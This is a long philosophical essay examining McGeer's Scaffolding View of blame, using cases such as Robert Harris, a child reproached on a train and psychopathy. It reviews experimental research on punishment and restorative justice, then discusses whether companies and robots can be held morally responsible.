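Suppose the friend discovers the lie in the man's papers after his funeral. She may resent it even more because he can never explain himself. McGeer accepts that her blame cannot serve its primary function with him. But McGeer thinks blame has acquired other, related functions, and that it can be appropriate "in an expanded sense" when it serves one of them.

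Most of McGeer's examples are signals. When the friend tells her brother what the man did, she conveys that the man could respond to moral reasons, and perhaps that someone close to him ought to have held him to account. She also conveys that she keeps to norms of honesty herself and would have confronted him if she could. Her brother may learn how people react to such lies, so the blame can still scaffold him even though its target is dead. McGeer refers readers to David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas's signalling theory of blame for a fuller discussion.

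Signalling alone puts few limits on whom to blame. This counts against dropping scaffolding from the theory on the grounds that signalling, if it can justify blaming the dead, might justify blaming the living too. The people of Autun could have condemned the rats to show how seriously they took the theft of grain, and a factory manager can blame an innocent junior employee to show that he cares about safety. McGeer avoids such results because one of her signals is a claim that the target has or had the relevant capacity, which is false of the rats.

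So a signalling theory needs some account of who is a fit target for blame, but it need not be McGeer's. A defender of the more usual view can say the friend signals that the man was able to tell the truth when he lied, and keep the rest of the signalling theory unchanged.

Signalling also doesn't explain resentment that nobody hears about. If the friend tells no one what she found, she signals nothing, but her resentment seems just as fitting. McGeer could reply that resentment usually serves as a signal, but that would not show why it fits this man, just as it would not show why silent resentment fits a living person.

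### Robert Harris

Gary Watson discusses a far more extreme wrongdoer in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (2012), the French translation of a 1987 paper on whether evil can put someone beyond the reach of blame. He quotes a long journalistic account of Robert Harris, who was on death row in California. In July 1978 Harris, then 25, and his younger brother wanted a car for a bank robbery, so they took one from two sixteen-year-old boys who were eating lunch in it. Harris promised not to hurt the boys and agreed to let them walk away, but then shot them both. About fifteen minutes later he was eating one of their hamburgers and laughing at his brother for feeling sick. He later told his sister that he had had his chance, had taken the road to hell, and had nothing more to say. Some fellow inmates planned a party for the day of his execution.

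Harris is a problem for the idea that blame is moral address. Lawrence Stern described reactive attitudes as invitations to dialogue, and Harris refuses all dialogue. If blame makes sense only when the wrongdoer might join in a moral conversation, the worst people are exempt from blame because they are so bad. Robert H. Wallace (not the R. Jay Wallace of the fairness argument) calls this a damning problem for Strawson's theory.

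Watson replies that communication need not be dialogue. A small child does not understand the demand for regard, whereas Harris understands it and rejects it, and he means something by rejecting it. His rejection makes people more indignant. But Watson concedes that people who blame someone this extreme can only denounce him, without hope of an adequate reply.

McGeer was more hopeful about Harris in her 2014 paper. In *Scaffolding Agency* she suggests that he may be a good example of a recalcitrant wrongdoer, but warns that acquired sociopathy could complicate the case. So in her view he is a fit target for blame if he is merely refusing to respond, but not if his upbringing damaged him so badly that nothing could ever reach him.

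Most people who read about the murders feel indignant without waiting for this information, and they might not stop if they had it. Watson points out that readers can see Harris is incapable of friendship or sympathy well before they learn about his childhood, and that seeing this does not make them less indignant.

Robert Harris was born more than two months early, hours after his father had beaten his mother. She came to hate her son, and pushed him away or hit him when he tried to touch her. His sister remembered that when he was ten, he cried and cried when Bambi's mother died. She said that other inmates raped him several times when he was in a federal detention centre as a teenager, and that he twice cut his wrists there. By the time he was a young man, he was torturing animals.

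Watson points out that all this explains Harris's cruelty without making him any less cruel. Readers think "No wonder!", but they need not think that he was bound to become a murderer, and most of his eight siblings managed fairly normal lives. Readers now see him as both a victim and a victimizer, and their sympathy and indignation conflict without either cancelling the other. They may also suspect that they would have turned out just as badly in his place, which makes them feel less entitled to blame him.

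McGeer's two conditions don't explain this ambivalence. On her view, the fact that Harris cried at *Bambi* as a boy might even be a reason to blame him as a man, because it shows that he once had some sensitivity to build on. But it makes most readers less inclined to blame him. McGeer can fairly reply that her conditions concern who is a fit target of blame, and that people can have other reasons to blame a fit target less wholeheartedly. The ambivalence then shows that being a fit target does not settle how we should respond to someone. The indignation readers feel first is a bigger problem for her view, since it does not seem to depend on any hope of changing Harris.

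### Blame as protest

Some philosophers think blame does not depend on such hope. McGeer reports that a growing number reject the idea that fairness to the wrongdoer should decide when to blame. They think it matters at least as much that blame can defend a victim's rights, express support for moral norms, or show that we refuse to be on friendly terms with someone bad. If so, blame may be appropriate even when the wrongdoer lacks the capacity to comply with the norm he broke. Among these philosophers, McGeer includes Matthew Talbert, who connects blame with protest, and Pamela Hieronymi, who thinks a more general capacity "to stand in interpersonal relationships" may be enough.

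This approach easily handles the cases that give McGeer trouble. Harris treated two boys' lives as worthless, and people can object to that whether or not objecting does him any good. The dead liar cared too little about his friend's trust, and she can object to that too. A crowd may protest outside the embassy of a dictator who will never hear of it, and nobody thinks that makes the protest misplaced.

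However, blame must require more than ill will. Watson observes that a child can be spiteful and a psychotic patient hostile, yet we exempt them. A protest theorist could answer that a three-year-old doesn't understand enough for her spite to mean what an adult's would. That is plausible, but it again makes blame depend on a capacity, this time the capacity to understand what one is doing to other people. Someone could have that capacity without being able to do better.

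McGeer thinks that some capacity to track moral considerations must be central to any defensible theory, but she says she cannot defend this assumption in the paper. She could try to combine the two approaches by saying that ill will makes blame fitting and the chance of a response gives people a reason to voice it. This seems sensible, and it explains why the friend can resent a dead man and why she would rather have confronted him while he was alive. But McGeer would then have to give up the central claim of the Scaffolding View, that the chance of a response determines who is a fit target.

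### Reproaching a child on a train

With children, the worry is that the view treats too many people as appropriate targets of blame. Daphne Brandenburg's *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger* (2019) describes a four-year-old on a train who is so excited that he screams about everything he sees and keeps pushing his father's shoulder. His father is really angry and tells him to be quiet and look at the people he is bothering. The boy steals a few glances around him and whispers for a quarter of an hour, until the train approaches a big station and he gets loud again.

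The father's anger helps the boy notice the other passengers. But the boy cannot yet notice them reliably on his own, so Brandenburg thinks he does not deserve blame. She says his father *reproaches* him, and she uses "blame" for one kind of reproach. Anyone who reproaches people tells them that what they did was objectionable and calls for some response. Someone who blames them also tells them that they showed ill will or disregard, which she thinks is true only of people who were already able to respond to the reasons they ignored. People are suitable targets of reproach as long as it can make a moral reason more salient to them, now or in the future, and may move them to act on it.

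She therefore rejects Vargas's suggestion that we are usually pretending when we hold young children responsible. On her account, the father's anger and reproach are sincere, and he doesn't attribute to the boy an ability the boy lacks.

Her other main example comes from a Louis Theroux documentary about people with severe brain damage. A man called Earl bursts in and abuses his mother until she cries. Theroux guesses that Earl has just lost a video game, points out that he is taking it out on his mother, and says he should apologize. "Why? She doesn't care," Earl replies. Theroux looks pointedly at the mother. Earl looks at her too, then goes over, says sorry and hugs her.

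Brandenburg thinks Theroux's reproach enabled Earl to respond to his mother's distress, though it probably won't make him any better at noticing it by himself. She admits that this reading is optimistic, because Earl may have wanted Theroux to like him or felt threatened by him. We can't tell from one television scene which explanation is right. But her argument requires only that reproach can sometimes help people see a reason they would otherwise have missed. This is easy to accept, since someone who talks for too long at a meeting may not realize it until another person complains.

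### Whether the Scaffolding View can tell reproach from blame

Brandenburg objects that McGeer cannot distinguish people who respond only to reproach from people who can already respond to moral reasons. The boy on the train is clearly susceptible to scaffolding, so on McGeer's view he seems as fit a target of resentment as an adult who shouts on trains because he doesn't care about other people.

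It is harder to say whether Earl is a fit target of blame, because that depends on what counts as scaffolding. If help that lasts only a moment counts, he is a fit target too. If only lasting improvement counts, he probably isn't, but then a four-year-old is a fitter target than a grown man. Both results are unattractive, since most people would think it wrong to resent Earl or the child the way the friend resents the liar.

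McGeer and Pettit test excuses by asking whether urging would have been useless or out of place, but this does not help with Earl. He apologized when Theroux urged him to, and urging him beforehand might have worked equally well, so his brain injury seems not to excuse him. McGeer's high bar for exemption doesn't settle the matter either, because although there is excellent evidence that Earl has a neurological disorder, the disorder has not made him unreachable.

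McGeer could reply that reproach and blame differ only in strength. Brandenburg anticipates this reply and argues against it. First, "you can already do better" and "you can learn to do better" are different messages, and only the former is traditionally part of blame. Second, sceptics such as Derk Pereboom and Per-Erik Milam think nobody deserves resentment and would like to see less of it. If mild reproach develops people's moral agency as well as resentment does, McGeer has not given these sceptics any reason to keep resentment.

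Her third reason is that we need the distinction to criticize one another. Suppose people give a stranger electric shocks because a man in a white coat tells them to. If hardly anyone in their position could have responded to the reasons to stop, a witness could still reproach them, but she should hesitate before feeling indignant. The distinction also lets us criticize people for holding back. A nurse who never tells a patient that he has hurt her, because he could not have known better by himself, may be withholding something he would want to know and could respond to.

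The reason about the sceptics seems the most serious for McGeer, because it concerns whether her theory defends blame at all. Whether resentment achieves anything that milder criticism doesn't is partly an empirical question. The first reason is also difficult for her, because she interprets "You could have done otherwise" as a remark about what someone can learn to do, which is very nearly what Brandenburg means by reproach.

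She could accept Brandenburg's proposal and say that susceptibility makes people fit for reproach, while blame requires that they were already able to respond when they acted. She would then reach the right verdicts about the boy, Earl and the liar. But she would be combining a scaffolding view of reproach with the more usual view of blame, and her view of blame would again face the problem of unexplained failure.

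Another option is to let blame grow with ability. On McGeer's account moral skill comes in degrees, so the father's reproach need not turn into blame at a particular age. As the boy gets better at noticing other passengers, his father can reasonably resent it more when he ignores them. This fits how people bring up children, as Strawson saw. But how much to blame the boy would then depend on what he could already do, and McGeer's minimal requirement doesn't take that into account.

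### What the view predicts about psychopathy

People with psychopathy typically feel little guilt or empathy, and many deceive or hurt others without apparent remorse. On the Scaffolding View, whether they are exempt from blame depends on whether the disorder prevents blame from making them more sensitive to moral reasons. The answer can differ from person to person, so a diagnosis alone would not be enough to exempt someone.

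Three men diagnosed with psychopathy could differ in how they respond to blame. One ignores every reproach. Another learns to avoid acts that get him into trouble, but nothing anyone says could make him care about the people he harms. The third, slowly and with a lot of help, begins to see another person's distress as a reason to stop. Under McGeer's requirement, the first man is exempt if he cannot respond to blame, the second is exempt because he does not respond to it as moral address, and the third is not exempt.

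Clinicians could not test this prediction just by finding out whether treatment works. A programme that halved reoffending might have changed men of the second kind, the third kind, or both. As with Nora and Paul, the difference would show mainly when nobody was watching. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a programme might change nobody if it was badly designed, or if it relied on rewards and never asked the men to answer for what they had done.

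Other theories would draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Watson contrasts Harris, whose moral concern is inverted, with the psychopath, who he suggests lacks moral understanding. If he is right, the more usual view would exempt psychopaths because of what they could not understand when they acted, even if some of them could learn to understand it later. McGeer notes that Indicativists might even stop judging psychopaths by the quality of their will, if it turned out to reveal nothing about their capacity to govern themselves by norms. A protest theorist is more likely to count a psychopath's contempt as real contempt, whatever its cause.

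The man who learns only what gets him into trouble is perhaps the hardest case for McGeer. Suppose he cheats a widow out of her savings. On the Scaffolding View, she may try to deter him, but he is no more a fit target of her resentment than a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa. Yet unlike the dog, he could explain exactly why she is angry with him, and he may have used that knowledge to plan the fraud.

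## What experiments show about the effects of blame

McGeer makes two claims that experiments can test. She thinks that people who blame a wrongdoer want him to change his attitude, and that blame fairly often gets him to change it. Most of the relevant experiments use small fines in laboratory games, which are very different from a friend's resentment of a lie, but the results still bear on both claims.

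### What makes punishment satisfying

McGeer helped test what people want when they punish. *Get the Message* (2014), by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, reports three studies of how satisfied people feel after punishing someone who treated them badly. In one, described in Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014), Princeton students had two minutes to solve anagrams, earning ten cents for each one. Each student's partner was supposedly another person but was really a computer program that always solved one anagram fewer than the student. The students generally proposed to split the joint earnings about evenly, while the partner always proposed to keep everything. The experimenters averaged the two proposals, so if a pair earned $1.90, the student would get only about 48 cents.

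Most students then had a chance to reduce the partner's earnings. Some of those who did so heard nothing back. The rest got a message in which the partner admitted to being greedy. In some messages the partner saw nothing wrong with that, and in others the partner now saw what was wrong with it. Only the repentant message made punishment satisfying. Students who got the unrepentant message, or none, were no more satisfied than students who had no chance to punish. Only those with a repentant partner tended to agree that everyone had got what they deserved.

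This is good evidence that victims care about an offender's attitude. It also gives some support to McGeer's account of desert, since the students' judgments of what people deserved depended on whether the offender had learned something. But a partner who calls himself a jerk presumably feels bad about himself, so a retributivist could say the students were pleased because he had suffered more.

A repentant message may instead please victims by restoring their standing. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues (2022) compared a message of moral change with one that gave the victim back some power. Both had positive effects, but the message of moral change had stronger ones.

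Even so, people may be satisfied by an outcome they weren't aiming at. The friend would be glad if the liar became honest after reading a novel, but that doesn't show that she resents him in order to improve him. A later paper, *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, raises this problem about the earlier research, suggesting that an offender's change of heart may please victims whether or not their punishment caused it.

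### Punishing someone who will never know

A better test of motives is whether people still punish when the punished person can't receive a message. *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies of this kind with Americans recruited online. In the first, 74 people said what they would do in a game where one player could destroy some of another's money for no gain. They could cut the first player's bonus, at some cost to themselves. Some read that he would know about the cut, and others that he would never learn there had been a bonus. The second study, with 41 people, made punishment free and always secret. The third used real money and had 180 participants, but only two of its five groups could punish anyone for a wrong.

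Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that people were no less likely to punish when the target would never know. If people punished only to send a message, they would have no reason to punish in secret.

These studies are too small to show that the message makes no difference, though. If the five groups in the third study were equal in size, each of the two punishing groups had 36 people. If 60% of people would punish openly but only 45% in secret, a standard statistical test on groups of that size would miss the difference about three times in four.

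A larger experiment did find a difference. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) studied 111 young men in Zurich, each of whom played 54 games with different partners. In each game, the man and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. The man could then spend up to five more francs to punish the trustee, who lost two francs for each one spent. The trustee would learn about the punishment in only some of the games.

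When the men were the victims, they were more likely to punish trustees who returned nothing than those who returned a fair amount, even in secret (Cohen's *d* = 0.61, where psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). The effect was larger when the trustee would learn about the punishment (*d* = 1.08). The men were also more likely to punish in secret when the trustee had chosen how much to return than when a computer had chosen for him (*d* = 0.62), and this difference was largest when they got nothing back. So a dislike of unequal payoffs can't fully explain why they punished.

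People therefore seem to have both motives. They will pay to hurt someone who has wronged them even if he never finds out, and they will pay more if he does. Crockett and colleagues point out that the wish to teach him something may not explain all of the extra punishment, because some of the men may have wanted to hurt his feelings as well as cost him money.

The men could also punish trustees who had cheated only the bystander. They did so less often, and the difference was in how often they punished secretly. Being the victim seems to have made them keener to hurt the trustee but not keener to send him a message. Victims feel resentment, whereas onlookers feel indignation, so this result is a problem for the view that resentment is mainly an attempt to communicate.

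Asking people why they punish may not reveal much about their motives. On a five-point scale, the men rated deterrence 3.06 on average as a motive and retribution only 1.75. Their ratings for deterrence correlated fairly well with how much more they spent on punishment when the trustee would find out (*r* = 0.42), but their ratings for retribution had almost no correlation with their secret punishment (*r* = 0.02). They either did not recognize retribution as a motive or did not like to admit it.

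McGeer can accept that people punish in secret. She claims that blame developed because it improved people's behaviour, and a motive can operate even when it does not serve the function it developed for. People enjoy artificially sweetened drinks, for example, although a taste for sweetness presumably evolved because sugar provides energy. She could add that secretly docking someone's pay is not moral address, so these experiments may have measured something other than blame. That seems fair, but it also applies to Funk's students, who docked someone's pay and had no chance to say why.

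### Whether people pay more to change someone's mind

The paper that questioned what satisfaction shows also reports a direct test of whether people punish partly to change someone's mind. Participants in Cologne played in groups of four for real money. Each had four euros to keep or put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings, at one euro for every four they took away. Some groups knew they would later find out how much the other players regretted their contributions and what they would contribute in future. The experimenters reasoned that people with this motive should punish more when they know they will see the result.

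They did not. Among the 203 participants who understood the game, the standardized effect was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But players had put in almost three quarters of their money on average, so there was little to punish, and about 70% punished nobody. Knowing that they would see the result may also have reminded some players that punishment might achieve nothing.

The experiment also tested whether people want to know that they have changed someone, as distinct from wanting to change them. For example, a teacher may write careful comments on the last essay of the year even though she will never see the student's next one.

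The same paper describes research that is more favorable to McGeer's view. In one experiment, people chose a milder punishment if the offender would read why he was getting it. They seem to have treated the explanation as a partial substitute for the penalty, which makes little sense if they only wanted to make him worse off.

### How the person blamed takes it

Much less research measures what blame does to the wrongdoer. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment* (2020), found that people *expect* a punishment that communicates something without imposing a loss on the offender to be as effective as one that imposes a loss. This helps explain why people tell each other off, but it isn't evidence that doing so works, because most of us rarely learn how someone we criticized behaved afterwards.

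Vel-Palumbo (2023) argues in *Making sense of punishment* that offenders' reactions to a punishment depend on the message they think it conveys. A European research project involving Gollwitzer reached a similar conclusion. According to its summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research website (*Towards a more inclusive and effective paradigm for achieving criminal justice*), offenders who thought the punisher cared about the relationship saw their punishment as more legitimate and were more motivated to change. Those who thought the punisher was selfish or spiteful became defensive and hostile, and were less willing to change.

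This fits McGeer's claim that blame is effective only if people experience it as moral address. The liar is more likely to listen if he thinks his friend is angry because she cares about their friendship than if he thinks she is enjoying herself. But if the Zurich results are typical, victims want to hurt the offender more than onlookers do. The people with most reason to resent a wrong may therefore be the most likely to seem spiteful when they blame, and sometimes the offender will be right to see them that way.

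Willingness to change is also a modest result, because an offender may sincerely intend to do better while the reproach is fresh and forget about it by the following month. Gneezy, Imas and Madarász (2014) similarly argue in *Conscience Accounting* that people who have just done something wrong are more inclined to do good, but that the inclination weakens as their guilt wears off. If so, researchers who measure how people behave an hour after a reproach could mistake a passing mood for an improvement in responsiveness to reasons.

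Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which is about what one did, from shame, which is about the kind of person one is. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez compared the two in *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), using interviews with 476 jail inmates. Inmates who were prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the year after release. The results for shame were mixed. Inmates who were prone to shame tended to blame other people for what they had done, which was associated with more reoffending, but shame without this tendency to blame others was associated with less.

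McGeer's account of the first exchange between the friend and the liar mentions guilt and shame together, and these results suggest that she may need to separate them. "You lied to me" may do more good than "You're a liar". However, the study measured lasting differences between people and did not test how they respond to criticism. Inmates who feel guilty easily may have cared more about other people to begin with, in which case their guilt would be a sign of their responsiveness to moral reasons, not its cause.

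### When offenders meet the people they harmed

In a restorative justice conference, an offender meets the victim, usually with supporters of both and a trained facilitator. They talk about what happened, how it affected people, and what the offender could do to repair the harm. Among practices tested in randomized trials, this is probably the closest to the exchange McGeer describes.

Heather Strang and colleagues reviewed ten such trials, covering nearly 1,900 offenders, in *Restorative Justice Conferencing* (2013). Offenders assigned to a conference reoffended less over the following two years than those who were not, by about 0.15 standard deviations. This means that roughly 56% of the conference group did better than the average member of the comparison group, compared with 50% if conferences had no effect. Victims who took part were also more satisfied with how the authorities had handled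 their cases.

Yotam Shem-Tov, Steven Raphael and Alissa Skog found a larger effect in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* (2024), a study of a San Francisco conferencing programme for teenagers aged 13 to 17 who faced charges such as burglary and assault. Random assignment to the programme instead of ordinary prosecution lowered the chance of another arrest within six months by 19 percentage points, or 44%. The difference was still there four years later, so the conferences probably did more than cause a burst of guilt.

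Because these trials assigned people at random, they are the best evidence that something like McGeer's exchange can change how wrongdoers behave. It is harder to say which part of the process changed them. In San Francisco, teenagers who completed their agreement avoided prosecution, so they had a strong incentive to cooperate and also escaped whatever harm a prosecution would have done them. Adults also helped them keep the agreement. Some of the teenagers might have done just as well with the help and the dropped charges but without meeting the victim.

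Conferences also differ from ordinary resentment because a facilitator prepares everyone in advance and can step in if the victim becomes abusive, whereas nobody does this when the friend telephones the liar. In the trials that Strang and colleagues reviewed, offenders had agreed to a conference before random assignment, so the trials provide little evidence about people who refuse to listen.

Arrest records also don't show why someone has stopped offending. A burglar may stop because he now thinks about the people whose homes he entered, or because he wants to avoid another conference. An offender who has become better at not getting caught will look the same in the records as one who has reformed.

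### Being watched

McGeer and Pettit's account predicts that people will behave better when they have an audience, and on the whole they do behave slightly better. *Does Observability Affect Prosociality?* (2018), a meta-analysis by Alex Bradley, Claire Lawrence and Eamonn Ferguson, combined results from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and acting for other people's benefit. Observation therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in such behaviour.

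The best-known finding in this area has not replicated so well. In 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it as when a picture of flowers did. But Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) found in two meta-analyses of later experiments that such pictures do not make people more generous. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox (2019) did find an effect on bad behaviour such as littering and theft, which pictures of eyes reduced by about 35% across fifteen experiments. The pictures may be better at discouraging people from breaking rules than at encouraging them to give.

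Experiments on the eyes effect, whether or not they replicate it, are weak evidence for or against McGeer and Pettit's view, because nobody accepts a poster as a guide to what he ought to do. Crockett and colleagues mention experiments that test the view more closely, in which one person divides a sum of money between himself and someone else. People gave away more when they expected the recipient to send them a written message afterwards, even though the recipient could do nothing to them except say what she thought.

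But people might give more because expecting a message makes them think about the recipient, or because they dislike reading insults. Only the first would be the kind of sensitivity McGeer and Pettit describe. To tell these apart, researchers would have to see how the same people behave later, when nobody can write to them.

### The missing experiment

*Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003), by David Masclet and colleagues, comes close to the right comparison. Participants played several rounds of a game much like the one in Cologne. In some groups, players could fine one another, and in others they could only register disapproval, which cost its target no money. At first, disapproval raised contributions about as much as fines did, but over time the fines worked better. Blame can evidently influence people without a penalty. However, players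 could see what others contributed in every round, so the experiment can't show whether players who received disapproval had become more responsive to reasons or had only learned what annoyed the group.

No published study seems to have compared blame with a plain incentive and then tested how people act in a new situation when nobody is watching. Such a study would not be very hard to run. Researchers could take people who had kept an unfair share of joint earnings and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would hear from the angry partner they had cheated and could reply. The second would pay a fine that people dislike about as much as being told off. The third would get a calm explanation of why the split was unfair, and the fourth would get no response.

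A month later, everyone would do an apparently unrelated task. Each person would roll a die in private and receive a bonus, taken from a stranger's pay, for reporting a six. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but they could estimate how many people in each group had, because only about 17% should roll a six. If 35% of the people who had paid a fine reported a six, about 22% of those who rolled something else must have lied. If 25% of the people who had faced an angry partner reported one, about 10% of those who rolled something else must have lied.

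A result like that would be much better evidence for the Scaffolding View than a fall in reoffending, because a wish to avoid further reproach could hardly explain it. If the two groups lied equally often, blame would look more like one deterrent among others, at least for small wrongs between strangers. If the group that got the calm explanation were as honest as those who had faced an angry partner, people would still seem to need moral feedback from one another, but McGeer would need another reason why it should take the form of resentment.

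## The case for and against holding companies and robots responsible

Several years before he wrote about unexplained failure with McGeer, Pettit argued that holding someone responsible can help make them responsible. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) he applied the idea to companies, nations and other groups. He thinks a group can be responsible for what it does, in addition to any responsibility its members have.

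In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The judge who led the official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. A later prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed, largely because English law then allowed a conviction only if at least one senior person in the company was also guilty of the crime. Many people would say the company was more to blame than anyone in it, and Pettit's theory explains how that could be true.

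### How a company can do what none of its directors wanted

On Pettit's account, an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the agent can judge which options are better or worse, and the agent can act on that judgment. He and Christian List give much the same conditions in their book *Group Agency* (2011). A ferry company seems able to meet them. It decides whether ships sail, its board can discuss whether sailing is safe, and its crews carry out the board's decisions.

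List and Pettit argue that a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments. This is their answer to a sceptic who might say that "the company's judgment" is just shorthand for what the directors think. Suppose three directors have to decide whether a faulty ferry should sail. They agree that it should sail only if the fault is minor, the crew can manage it and the weather will be calm.

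| | Is the fault minor? | Can the crew manage it? | Will it be calm? | Should the ferry sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director thinks the ferry should stay in port. But if the company's rule is to vote on the first three questions separately and act on the answers, the ferry will sail, because each question gets two votes out of three.

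Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), doubt that this makes a group responsible in its own right. The members chose the group's purpose and how it makes decisions, and they wanted a procedure whose results could differ from their own opinions. The group also acts only through them. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that ultimate responsibility lies with the members, and that holding the group itself responsible would be unfair.

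This seems right about the three directors, who could see what their votes added up to and should have stopped the ferry. It is less convincing for a large company, where different departments may settle the three questions in different years and nobody sees the result. Each person then made a small mistake, and blaming each of them for it leaves out most of what went wrong. Hakli and Mäkelä can reply that the members together still control the company, but the members together, organized by its procedures, are more or less what Pettit means by the company.

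### Treating a group as if it were already responsible

Pettit thinks we may have reason to hold some groups responsible even if they are too loosely organized to meet his conditions. He calls this "responsibilizing" them and compares it to raising children. Parents treat a child "as if" she were fit to be held responsible in order to develop the self-awareness and self-regulation that responsibility requires. Pettit says the same of nations, which he regards as only "embryonic" group agents.

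A smaller example is a cycling club whose members ride dangerously through a village on Sundays. The club has no committee and nobody who answers letters. If the villagers insist that the *club* do something, the members may agree on some rules and appoint someone to deal with complaints. The club can then consider a complaint and act on it, which it could not do before.

This developmental rationale is close to the scaffolding view but claims less. Pettit still sets demanding conditions for being fit to be held responsible, but gives a reason to treat some agents as if they were fit before they meet those conditions. McGeer later drops the "as if", because she thinks an agent that can learn from blame is already fit to be held responsible.

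The comparison with children is inexact, because a child is already an individual who can hear a reproach, whereas the club can't receive one as a group until its members organize it. Blaming "the passengers on the 8.15 bus" would probably achieve nothing, because they have no reason to organize themselves. The rationale therefore works only for groups whose members have some tie to one another and can set up a way to answer criticism.

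### What responds when people blame a company

A company has no feelings of its own, but its members do. When newspapers condemn a ferry company, a manager who had nothing to do with the accident may still feel ashamed of working there. She may then push for a rule that no ship leaves until an officer has reported the doors shut. The rule would make the company better at noticing a danger to its passengers, and it may outlast her time there. The improvement would therefore belong to the company, even though a person's sensitivity to blame produced it.

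The company still needs people like her to maintain the rule, because new staff who don't know why it exists may start signing the report without checking the doors. A company is therefore a fairly good example of scaffolding, but it doesn't show whether blame could scaffold an agent with no human members to feel it.

A company may improve its safety record just to avoid fines, much as Paul, the manager, credited his juniors only to avoid being unpopular. But the company's motives are easier to check than his, since minutes and emails often show whether the board discussed people's safety or only the fines. A fine also falls partly on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, so how to punish a company is a separate question from whether it is a fit target of blame.

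### Robots that follow the rules

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Gogoshin starts from how people hold one another responsible, whereas most arguments about robots start from capacities robots seem to lack, such as consciousness or empathy. She argues that we hold people responsible mainly on the basis of their behaviour. We can't see other people's motives, we rarely ask about them when someone behaves well, and the explanations people give afterwards are unreliable.

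She also relies on the claim she later used against McGeer, that blame does not directly make people more responsive to moral reasons. In one of her examples, a man promised to help a friend move but stayed at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The promise was his reason to leave the bar, whether or not his friend resented him afterwards. The resentment only adds new obligations, such as a duty to apologize.

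She concludes that a morally responsible agent needs only the capacity to reliably act in accordance with moral norms. A robot with this capacity would be a responsible agent, and so a member of the moral community in Strawson's sense. She leaves it to engineers to find out whether anyone can build such a robot, though she mentions self-driving cars as a hopeful sign. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion can add another condition for membership, such as sentience.

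Her standard gives almost the opposite results to McGeer's. Dora, who tells the truth nine times out of ten and is unaffected by criticism, would presumably pass it. Carl, who grew up among swindlers and usually lies but learns from blame, would fail, since Gogoshin thinks adults who consistently break moral norms lack the relevant capacity. This is hard to accept, because a successful con man breaks the norm against deceiving people every day, and few of his victims would agree that this makes him less responsible.

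Gogoshin also seems to move too quickly from what we can observe to what our practices are about. A doctor without a laboratory may diagnose an infection from a patient's temperature, but she is still looking for an infection, not a fever. Similarly, we judge people's motives from their behaviour, and we change our minds when we learn that someone trod on our hand by accident. Gogoshin accepts that we value good motives but claims that our practices don't let us detect them well enough. That may be true, but it wouldn't make behaviour the only thing we hold people responsible for.

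Gogoshin also considers robots that learn from blame. Engineers could give a robot simple reinforcement learning, so that people's negative reactions made it less likely to repeat an action. Citing McGeer and Jefferson, she suggests that a robot designed to respond adequately to our practices could count as fully responsible on theories like theirs. But she notes that what would count as an adequate response is unsettled, and that McGeer's goal is responsiveness to moral reasons, not just better behaviour. A robot that merely avoided whatever made people frown would, like the dog that stays off the sofa, behave better without responding to moral reasons.

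Kasirzadeh and McGeer also distinguish machines by whether they learn. They argue that a system that applies logical rules has only the kind of disposition that a glass has, whereas reinforcement learning lets a system acquire abilities through something like practice. They think these abilities differ enough from human habits and skills to form a third, "blended" kind. So on McGeer's approach, a robot that has to learn is a better candidate for responsibility than one whose designers got its rules right from the start. Learning is no such advantage in Gogoshin's main argument.

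### Holding a machine responsible in some ways but not others

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, takes a less demanding approach. As Gogoshin explains, he borrows Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility. An act is *attributable* to someone if it reflects their character. They are *answerable* for it if it reflects their judgment about what to do, and *accountable* for it if it reflects their regard for other people. A machine might be responsible in one of these ways but not the others.

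In 2016 a mother reported that a security robot had injured her sixteen-month-old son at a shopping centre in California. On an approach like Tigard's, we could ask whether the collision reflected a lasting tendency of the robot, such as ignoring small obstacles. If the robot could report why it had kept moving, we might call it answerable in a limited sense. But it was incapable of regard for the boy, so the mother's resentment towards it would be out of place.

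In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), a reply to Champagne, Tigard says that artificial agents are not close enough to us to have the same sorts of responsibility as people. But he thinks we should look for responsibility mainly in our relationships and practices, which can adapt to include machines, whereas Champagne thinks it has to depend on objective facts about the machine.

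The rats of Autun are a problem for any theory that relies only on adaptable practices, because people once adapted their practices to include rats. McGeer's susceptibility requirement would exclude the rats. Tigard builds on Strawson, Watson and Shoemaker, and cites neither McGeer nor Pettit in the notes to either paper. But he discusses machines that develop morally from experience, and warns that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are. His approach would probably benefit from something like McGeer's requirement.

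### Blaming something that feels nothing

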